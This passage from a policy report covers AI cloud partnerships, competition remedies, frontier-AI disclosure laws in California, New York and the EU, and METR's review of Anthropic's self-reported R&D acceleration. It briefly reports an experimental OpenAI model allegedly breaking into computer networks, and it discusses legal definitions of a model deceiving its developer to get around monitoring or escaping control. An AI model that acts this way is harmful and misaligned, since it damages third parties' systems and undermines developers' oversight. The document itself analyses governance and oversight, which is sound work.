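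- OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud. They still appear first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to.
- Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and other intellectual property through 2032, but OpenAI can now license them to others too.
- OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total limit that the companies have not published. Microsoft no longer pays a share of its own revenue to OpenAI.

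The share of revenue OpenAI pays Microsoft no longer depends on OpenAI's technical progress. Earlier terms tied it to the arrival of artificial general intelligence, so both companies had a financial interest in whether AGI had arrived, which nobody knew how to determine.

OpenAI was already working with Amazon, Microsoft's largest cloud rival, before the April amendment. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with AWS, index.vn reports. AWS also became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses. This exclusive arrangement is much narrower than the one with Microsoft, which OpenAI left around the same time.

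Microsoft booked $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, almost 11% of its total, and $24.1 billion in the whole of the previous financial year, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. Microsoft doesn't disclose how much of this is payment for computing and how much is its share of OpenAI's sales. Press reports say Microsoft receives 20% of those sales, but neither company has confirmed this.

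### What competition authorities found

The FTC, one of the two US competition agencies, studied the Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic partnerships. In January 2024 it ordered the five companies to provide information, and a year later its staff published a report. According to MLex's *US FTC issues report on AI partnerships, investments study* (2025), the staff worried that the partnerships could limit other firms' access to computing and engineering talent. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, said in the FTC's announcement that such deals could lock developers in and reveal sensitive information.

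The report was a study, so it accused nobody of breaking the law and imposed no duties. Two of the five commissioners dissented in part. One was Andrew Ferguson, who became chair a few days later. His *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) stressed AI's promise for innovation and growth. That August, *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), a review by the law firm Troutman, called the report's significance uncertain under the new administration. The investments have grown since the report. The staff counted just over $20 billion across all three partnerships, and by October 2026 Amazon and Google had put about $41 billion into Anthropic alone.

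Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined models and clouds separately. In an April 2024 update paper on foundation models, it counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few technology companies, and warned that the companies could use these deals to protect their market power. It then looked at several deals as possible mergers and stopped none of them. In March 2025, for instance, it decided that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained control, so there was no new merger to review.

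In July 2025 the panel running the CMA's cloud inquiry concluded that competition in cloud services was not working well, partly because fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. The panel ordered no remedies itself but recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the authority set rules for their conduct. The CMA planned to consider this in early 2026. An investigation of this kind can last nine months, and the rules come afterwards.

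The European Commission is closest to acting. It is using the Digital Markets Act, which places duties in advance on large platforms that it designates as "gatekeepers". In June 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that AWS and Azure should both count as gatekeepers because of their importance in the market, even though they do not meet the law's usual thresholds for users and revenue, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). The Commission later told Bloomberg that it had made no final decision, but people familiar with the matter expected one in November (*Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny*). The designation was still some weeks away in the latest report, TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*.

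Once the Commission designates them, the two companies would have six months to make their services work better with rivals' and to stop favouring their own products. AWS replies that European customers have more choice of cloud than ever. Microsoft has pointed to the size of Google, which is third in the market and not part of the case.

### Which remedies reach which layer

Merger control works best when one company tries to buy another outright. Nvidia gave up its purchase of the chip designer Arm in 2022 after the FTC sued to stop it. Merger reviews cost less than the other remedies, although delays can leave a small company without the money it needs. They do little about the links between clouds and model developers, because a cloud company can invest billions without gaining votes or control. They also can't undo a company's internal growth. Google built its chips, data centres and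 models largely by itself, so there is no single merger for an authority to block.

Lawmakers could widen the definition of a merger to cover large minority stakes that come with purchase commitments. Authorities would then learn of more deals in time to act, but they would still have to show that a particular deal harms competition. This would often be difficult because the market has several well-funded developers.

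Making it easier to switch providers would affect the cloud layer. Cloud providers have commonly charged customers to move data out, and their proprietary software makes leaving harder still. From January 2027 the EU's Data Act will ban switching charges, and designation under the Digital Markets Act could also require providers to unbundle services and make them work together, as Telecompaper's *Microsoft, AWS named gatekeepers under EU competition law* explains. The providers would have to pay for the engineering and would probably recover some of the lost fees through other prices. A bank that rents both storage and AI models from one cloud could benefit a good deal. Anthropic would benefit much less, because free data transfers would not cancel its $110 billion minimum commitment and software tuned for Amazon's Trainium chips does not run equally well on other chips.

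Limits on exclusive deals would more directly affect the link between clouds and developers. But companies have already negotiated away most formal exclusivity, and very large minimum purchases can have a similar effect, because a developer that must pay one cloud for capacity has little reason to rent the same capacity elsewhere. A useful rule might have to restrict how long these purchase commitments last or how much of a developer's computing they cover.

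A ban on long contracts would make computing more expensive, because a cloud company that cannot count on a customer for ten years will charge more or build less. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026 and went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It bought that capacity because computing was scarce, not because of regulation, but a ban would push more developers into the short-term market.

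Structural separation would force a company to give up one of its businesses. An authority might make Google spin off its AI laboratory or bar cloud companies from owning model developers. This is the only remedy that would remove the conflict of interest in a cloud company selling its rivals' models. It would also be the most expensive. Google would lose some of the savings from designing chips, data centres and models together, and the separated laboratory would have to rent computing at market prices. The legal fight could also last for years while the market changed.

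Separation would also leave the most concentrated layers unchanged, because neither ASML nor TSMC has a cloud or a frontier model to spin off. US, British and European authorities have no power to split TSMC into several foundries, and a split might lose the scale that lets it pay for new factories.

Publicly funded compute adds a supplier to the market but does not restrain the existing ones. Frost and colleagues list the UK's Compute Roadmap, the EU's AI Factories and Korea's National Sovereign AI Initiative among the schemes under way. Public machines can help universities and small developers that cannot afford commercial prices. But they do not reduce dependence on chip makers, because governments usually have to buy from Nvidia too.

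Competing at the frontier would take far more money. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer cost about £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to one H100. At the end of 2025, Anthropic used the equivalent of about 1.19 million H100s, or about 218 Isambards. At the same price per chip, a public programme of that size would cost about £49 billion, excluding electricity. Newer chips provide more computing for the money, but Anthropic has also kept growing. The EU plans to build much larger "gigafactories", but its €20 billion fund for them is much smaller than Anthropic's commitment to Google alone.

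Frost and colleagues say governments face a trade-off between resilience and duplicating enormous fixed costs. For most countries, a modest programme aimed at research is easier to justify than a national rival to OpenAI. Testing a model takes much less computing than training one, so even a small public computing system could help independent researchers test models if developers gave them enough access.

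### The case for leaving the ties in place

Defenders of integration argue that it pays for the investment that everyone wants. The cloud companies' older businesses paid for the data centres, and their stakes in developers gave them a reason to build before demand was certain. Without Amazon and Google, Anthropic might never have become a serious competitor to OpenAI, and customers would have had less choice. Frost and colleagues accept that integration can lower costs and encourage innovation, and describe competition among the largest firms as fierce.

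Some research suggests that innovative industries often start with many competing firms and end with a few. Control over inputs such as chips and data may later keep newcomers out. The intense competition of 2026 may therefore not last until 2036, when Anthropic's contract with Amazon ends.

The other half of the defence is that developers now use several clouds. OpenAI can sell its products anywhere, and Anthropic has built software that spreads its work across Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips. This is a real change since the FTC's report. A developer with several suppliers can bargain over new capacity and keep running if one has an outage or refuses to sell it more capacity.

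But using several suppliers also commits a developer to several minimum payments. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion in total, whether or not it uses the capacity, and all three are shareholders in the company. Under Anthropic Direct, its plan for greater independence, partners provide the land and electricity and run the data centres day to day, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. This would make Anthropic less reliant on clouds that compete with it but more reliant on equipment suppliers such as Broadcom.

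On balance, the evidence supports making switching easier and reviewing large investments more closely, both of which cost relatively little. The case for breaking up the largest companies is weaker while rivals are still catching up and nobody has shown that a split would lower prices by more than it raised costs.

### Smaller firms would still assess themselves

Safety concerns add less to the case for a breakup than one might expect. If a court ordered Google to spin off Google DeepMind, the new company would have the same safety staff, run the same tests, and still decide what to tell regulators. It would also need to raise money without Google's backing, so a bad test result that delayed a release might hurt it more.

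Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belongs to a cloud company, and Anthropic's biggest suppliers have no voting rights in it, but both developers still produce most of the evidence about their own models, just as Google and Meta do. A developer with fifty employees could also leave a worrying test out of its report, and it might have nobody on staff who could run the test properly.

Having more developers could help in one way, because rivals have a reason to expose one another's mistakes. But they can expose only the faults that show up in a released model, because they cannot see another company's unpublished tests.

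A cloud company that hosts a model could refuse to sell it until the developer handed over its safety test records. The FTC's study suggests that partners already receive sensitive information that others do not. But Amazon earns a fee when it sells Claude and owns part of Anthropic, which develops it, so a demand that delayed a release would cost Amazon money too.

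## How the law comes to rely on company reports

Unlike a cloud company that earns commission on a developer's models, a government loses no money when a release is delayed. It can also order the developer to disclose information that a cloud company would have to negotiate for. California, New York and the European Union (EU) all have laws that require disclosure from developers of frontier models. But these laws mostly require a developer to write its own safety rules, follow them and report the results.

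Suppose a San Francisco company had $2 billion in revenue last year, has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations, and plans to release it in January 2027. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) will take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act's rules for new general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

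Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet the AI Act's duties. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, and the Commission released it in July 2025. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. The AI Act's default threshold for these is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

Under all three sets of rules, the company writes the documents and makes the first judgement at every stage. The rules differ mainly in what the regulator gets to see:

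| Stage | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (signatories of the Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | The published version | The published version, unless the state adopts further rules | An unredacted copy |
| Risk threshold | The company's description | The company's description, "in detail" | Measurable tiers and the reasons for them |
| Test | A summary of the results | A summary of the results | Full relevant results, methods and sample outputs |
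| Decision to release | No separate filing | No separate filing | A detailed justification |
| Report | The published version, at release | The published version, at release | An unredacted report at release, or up to 15 business days later |
| Incident notice | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

### The framework and its thresholds

The company first writes a frontier AI framework. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, including how the company assesses catastrophic risk, secures its model weights and uses third parties. The company must publish the framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill sets no particular standards for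 the content of these documents.

These duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A smaller company with an equally powerful model doesn't need a framework. It must still report incidents, but its release report only has to cover basics such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses.

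Both states want to prevent catastrophic risks, which they define as foreseeable and material risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

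No test score corresponds to 50 deaths, though, so in both states the company decides which result counts as a warning. For example, a company might test novices to see what share of the steps in a plan for making a dangerous virus they can complete with the model's help, and its framework might require extra safeguards above 40%. A rival could choose 20% or 70%, and neither state requires an official to approve the threshold.

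The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives its signatories less freedom. A signatory must define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It must explain why these tiers keep the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin in case, for example, tests fail to reveal everything the model can do. The company must finalize the framework at least two weeks before the release, and then has five business days to send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. An EU official could therefore read the argument for the 40% threshold about a week before the model goes on sale, but the Code does not require the company to wait for a reply.

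### Testing and release

The company's own staff then run the virus test. Under the two state laws, they choose the method and the model version, except where the framework already commits them to one. The Code requires "state-of-the-art" evaluations and some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

If the novices complete 35% of the steps, the result is below the threshold, so the company can release the model without asking anyone's permission in California or New York. The Code also leaves the decision to the company, which may release the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

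By the day of release, the company must publish a transparency report. In both states, the report summarises the risk assessments and their results, describes how far outside evaluators were involved, and lists other steps taken under the framework. California's officials may learn the results when the first customers do, and the summary may show only that the model scored below the threshold. The company can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety or cybersecurity. It must explain the redactions where it can and keep the unredacted report for five years, but neither law gives officials routine access to it. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have let the state's attorney general request unredacted copies.

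The AI Office gets much more from a signatory, including at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples can reveal a flawed test, for instance if the virus transcripts show the model repeatedly refusing to answer. Five samples are not many, but the AI Office can ask for more.

The European public may see less than the AI Office does. Signatories have to publish a summary of their reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

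Companies also use powerful models internally before selling them. California and New York both require companies to submit a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use, normally every three months. A company can set another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in California, but in New York the regulator must agree to it.

### What counts as an incident

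After a model's release, regulators depend on the company to tell them when something goes wrong. California gives the company 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. New York gives it 72 hours, which can also start when the company learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so delaying a formal conclusion doesn't give it more time. In both states, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

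The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of the model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without injuring anyone, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The Code is broader, requiring its signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including theft of its weights, within five days, whether or not anyone was hurt.

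In July 2026, an experimental OpenAI model allegedly broke into several computer networks, including that of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fifteen states then demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Under SB 53, a break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage is a critical safety incident only if it fits the clause on deception. Even when a company files a report, California and New York exempt it from their public records laws.

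California can also learn about safety problems from developers' employees. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for safety who tell the attorney general about a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such warnings. New York's final law has no equivalent. The original bill protected whistleblowers, but legislators removed those provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

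### New York requires no outside audit

The final text of the RAISE Act, from the New York State Senate, does not require developers to hire an outside auditor, though some accounts of the Act say it does. Its two relevant provisions on third parties require only disclosure. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and the transparency report must state how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used none would have to say so.

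The confusion probably comes from the bill's history. When introduced, it required large developers to hire third-party auditors and send annual reports to the attorney general, according to MultiState. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill with wording almost identical to SB 53. Legislators negotiated some stronger provisions back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), but not the audit requirement. Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 on the understanding that this rewrite would follow, and signed the rewrite on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

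The Act does not require an audit, and in May 2026 its sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, introduced a bill to restore outside checks. The bill would require each large developer to hire a verifier every year to check whether the company had followed its framework, whether its redactions were lawful and whether its public statements matched the evidence (New York State Senate, 2026). The developer could not make payment depend on the result or hire a firm in which it had a financial stake. From 2029 it could hire only verifiers accredited by the state.

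The Act goes further than SB 53 in other ways. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run the system, and large developers will pay for it. The office can write rules, including ones that require companies to send it their frameworks or more information about incidents. Large developers must also file a statement identifying their main owners. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

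### When the EU's Code requires outside evaluators

The Code of Practice does require outsiders to test models. Under Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter, signatories must have independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, gives two exceptions:

- The company can demonstrate that its model is "similarly safe" to one whose compliance with the Code is already established. Comparable scores on benchmarks are part of the case it has to make.
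- The company cannot appoint a suitably qualified evaluator.

A company that relies on either exception must justify doing so in its report to the AI Office. If it uses an evaluator, it must explain its choice and supply any available report from the evaluator, as far as confidentiality allows.

The similarity exception suits minor updates, but the imagined company would struggle to use it for a model clearly more capable than any it had assessed before. The second exception is harder to predict because it depends on how many qualified evaluators are available. If there are only a few, several companies releasing models in the same month could all truthfully report that they found none.

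After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. Companies choose these evaluators by criteria they write and publish. The companies cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

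An external evaluator would not necessarily see the records of who approved the release or whether staff followed the framework, so their work does not amount to a compliance audit. The Code also mentions third-party auditors, but only where a company has them or considers them appropriate.

Most of the leading developers outside China have accepted these terms. About 26 companies signed at the start, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral (Kroet, 2025). The European Commission's list also includes Anthropic. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code restricts innovation. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list.

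A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the AI Act. It has to show by other means that it assesses and reduces systemic risks, and it lacks the legal certainty that signatories get, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). That certainty is limited, because the Code states that following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. But a company that has not signed has not promised to use external evaluators, so Meta could argue that its own testing is enough.

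### Systems that their makers certify

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software used to rank job applicants or decide who gets a loan. These rules would cover a bank that builds its own loan-scoring system.

For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the maker can certify its own system without an outside body, through a procedure called internal control. The maker checks its quality management, technical documentation and design process against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which is also used on toys and kettles. The main exception is biometrics, such as facial recognition, where the maker may need an independent assessor if it hasn't fully applied official standards. AI inside products such as medical devices goes through the existing checks for those products.

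These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in products.

### Why legislators chose this design

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have created a state board to oversee frontier models and required developers to hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. He wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology. He then convened a group of experts, whose recommendations shaped SB 53.

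The experts started from the fact that developers know the most about their own models. Few state employees could design a test of a model's virus-making skills, and SB 53 sends incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, an agency better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes. New York's legislature gave a similar reason in the findings that open its Act (New York State Senate, 2026). It wanted to use industry expertise and give the public access to what companies learn from their internal research.

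Testing methods also change quickly. If legislators had written the virus test and its 40% threshold into a statute, they would have to amend the law every time a better test appeared, whereas a company can revise its framework in days. The Code deals with the same problem by requiring the "state of the art", a standard that rises as methods improve.

Redacting public reports keeps dangerous details and trade secrets from people who could misuse them, but it also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to spot.

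Penalties for false statements are meant to make the reports believable. California's experts drew a comparison with tobacco companies, which knew smoking caused cancer and concealed it. If the imagined company published a score of 35% when its staff had measured 55%, it would probably have made a materially false statement, and the attorney general could sue. An honest and reasonable mistake would not count. The penalties give a company's lawyers a reason to check what its safety team publishes, which a voluntary promise might not.

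The fines are small. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1 million on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes. An earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum penalty of $10 million, according to the committee's analysis. A public lawsuit over a false safety claim would probably worry a large developer more than the fine.

These reasons explain why the states rely on company reports, but not why the audits disappeared. A shortage of experts in government is, if anything, a reason to use private auditors. So is the need to protect trade secrets, because an auditor can read confidential documents without publishing them. According to MultiState, California's experts had recommended third-party audits. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, which would have given auditors several years to set up in business. The bill's supporters dropped that requirement,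 along with the higher penalty, to address opponents' concerns. Several business and technology groups opposed the bill or demanded amendments, while Anthropic supported it. Unlike California and New York, Illinois has since passed a law that requires audits.

### Full compliance with a weak framework

A large developer can violate SB 53 in four ways: failing to publish or send a required document, making a false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its own framework. The RAISE Act adds little to this list beyond penalties for missing or false ownership filings and unpaid fees. A company does not violate either law merely by setting its threshold too high.

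If the San Francisco company's novices complete 45% of the virus plan, they exceed its threshold of 40%, and the company would break the law by releasing the model without the extra safeguards. A rival might get the same 45% from an equally dangerous model but have a threshold of 70%. It could release its model without extra safeguards, publish an accurate report and comply fully, so the law would penalise only the more cautious company.

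The cautious company can also raise its threshold. Both states allow a developer to change its framework as long as it publishes the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. The company could raise the threshold to 50%, release the model the next day and explain the change three weeks later. The explanation must not be misleading, but it doesn't have to convince anyone.

Vague wording offers similar protection. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety framework. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied (Nolan, 2026). The group argued that if the framework's wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Whoever is right, the group could make this accusation only because OpenAI had made a commitment specific enough to argue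 about, and that may lead companies to make fewer such commitments.

Companies still face some outside checks. Frameworks are public, so researchers can compare them, and a threshold of 70% would look bad beside a rival's 40%. A framework that skipped one of the ten required subjects would not comply. New York's requirement to describe each subject "in detail" may give its attorney general more grounds for enforcement, although no court has interpreted it yet. Both laws also leave other legal duties in place, so victims of a disaster could still sue for negligence.

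Gounardes's bill would do little about weak thresholds. The verifier would report whether the company had followed its framework and where the framework needed clearer wording, but would not have to judge whether a 70% threshold was safe.

The gap is narrower in the EU because the AI Act itself requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever their frameworks say. The Code also requires signatories to review, at least once a year, whether their frameworks are adequate and whether they have followed them. Each company does this review itself, but the AI Office can disagree with it and now has enforcement powers. However, to show that a 70% threshold is too high, its officials would have to start largely from the company's own test results.

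## What the record shows about self-assessment

Officials can rely on a company's test results only as far as the company has reason to report them honestly, and sometimes it has strong reasons not to.

### When hiding a bad result pays

Suppose a developer's staff get a worrying test result shortly before a release. If they report it, the company has to wait some months while its engineers build better safeguards. Leaving conscience aside, the company gains by withholding the result when

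G > pL + H

G is the extra profit from releasing the model now instead of later, and p is the chance that someone discovers what the company withheld. L is what the company would then lose in fines, lawsuits and departing customers. H is the company's share of the expected cost of harm from the model.

These figures are invented. An early release is worth $300 million, and exposure would cost the company $500 million. The model has a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster that does $20 billion in damage, and courts would make the company pay a quarter of that. H is 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million.

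| | No outside check | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from early release (G) | $300 million | $300 million |
| Chance of exposure (p) | 10% | 60% |
| Expected loss from exposure (pL) | $50 million | $300 million |
| Expected harm to the company (H) | $50 million | $50 million |
| Net gain from withholding | $200 million | −$50 million |

The company breaks even when the chance of exposure is 50%. Its calculation doesn't include the $150 million in expected damage to everyone else.

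An outside check mostly works by raising p, the chance of exposure, so it achieves little where L, the loss from exposure, is small. If California's maximum fine of $1 million were the whole loss, pL + H would be only $51 million even if exposure were certain, and withholding would still pay. So most of the deterrent has to come from customers, investors and courts, who can react only to findings they hear about. A contract that lets the developer black out an auditor's findings therefore weakens the audit, even if the auditor saw everything.

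A company that fears a bad result can also skip the test, which leaves no incriminating record.

The formula treats the company as one person who knows that the result is bad. Dozens of employees may know, and any of them might object, resign or call a journalist, which raises p even without an auditor. Results are also often ambiguous, so staff who want to release a model can accept the favorable interpretation without thinking of it as concealment.

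### Anthropic's account and METR's

The closest comparison so far between a developer's account and an outsider's is about how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The speedup matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may reach dangerous capabilities before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for it, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes as AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

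In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic wrote that its models now produced a "large majority" of the code added to its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic also said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...".

Meanwhile Anthropic had invited in Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that tests frontier models. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic showed them benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys and forecasts. METR did not ask to use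 the models themselves, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

METR needed a capability measure that was comparable over several years, so it used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single scale. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. The unreleased models were important because anyone watching only public launches would miss the newest part of the trend.

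METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its estimates vary a good deal with the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
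| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only uncertainty in each model's score, and that changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty can move the estimate from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later years look faster.

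METR based its overall judgement on the interviews and other internal evidence as well as the benchmarks, and the team was not unanimous. The judgement applies only to "well-specified tasks", the kind a benchmark can grade. How far the gains carry over to open-ended work is uncertain.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably contributed a lot in late 2025. Taken literally, 80% of a doubling means that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. Whether Anthropic had reached its threshold could therefore depend on whether speed-ups from other causes, such as hiring, counted.

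### What the public version left out

METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

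METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration under way, KSL reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but disagreed about the threshold, which it thought those models had plausibly already crossed.

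The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at 2. The public sentence was defensible, since the company's best estimate was below that threshold, and a prosecutor would struggle to call it a false statement under California's law. But a reader of the public version would have thought the question was settled, when the private version made clear that it was still open.

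Imprecise measurement can't explain that gap, because the same company wrote both versions from the same data. Confidentiality explains it only partly, because a rival could not speed up its own research by learning that Anthropic might have passed a factor of two.

### The redactions and Anthropic's reply

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (getting more from the same computing power), and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions and indicate where they depended on information readers could not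 see.

The public can read that METR found no strong bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next twelve months, but cannot examine the analysis behind this finding. METR is unsure of it because its view changed several times as it received more detailed information. It acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote, in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap for going faster and so make the risks worse. He also called the information commercially sensitive.

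If a training method doubles the pace of progress, describing it in public could give others a roadmap and do real damage. Redacting it also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and nobody outside the company can tell which purpose a given redaction serves. An official with a duty of confidentiality could read the full version without giving anyone else a roadmap.

METR was not fully independent of Anthropic either. It took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free. Bot Mutiny reports that one team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

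In an earlier amendment to its share-sale filing, Anthropic had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, it changed its formal position and wrote that it had determined it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner points out that one day earlier Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

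METR may have prompted the change, or Anthropic may have been about to make it anyway. McCandlish had already promised an analysis of where the company stood. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and misleading investors carries heavier penalties than misleading readers of a safety report.

### Earlier reviews of Anthropic's reports

Earlier, in May 2026, METR (2026) had found problems with Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including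 METR's own tests.

A miscounted answer looks more like carelessness than deceit, though it matters in a small survey. Parts of the record are better. In March, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's separate report on whether the same model might sabotage the company's work generally presented its evidence clearly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted passages, but did neither.

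### How the whole industry scores

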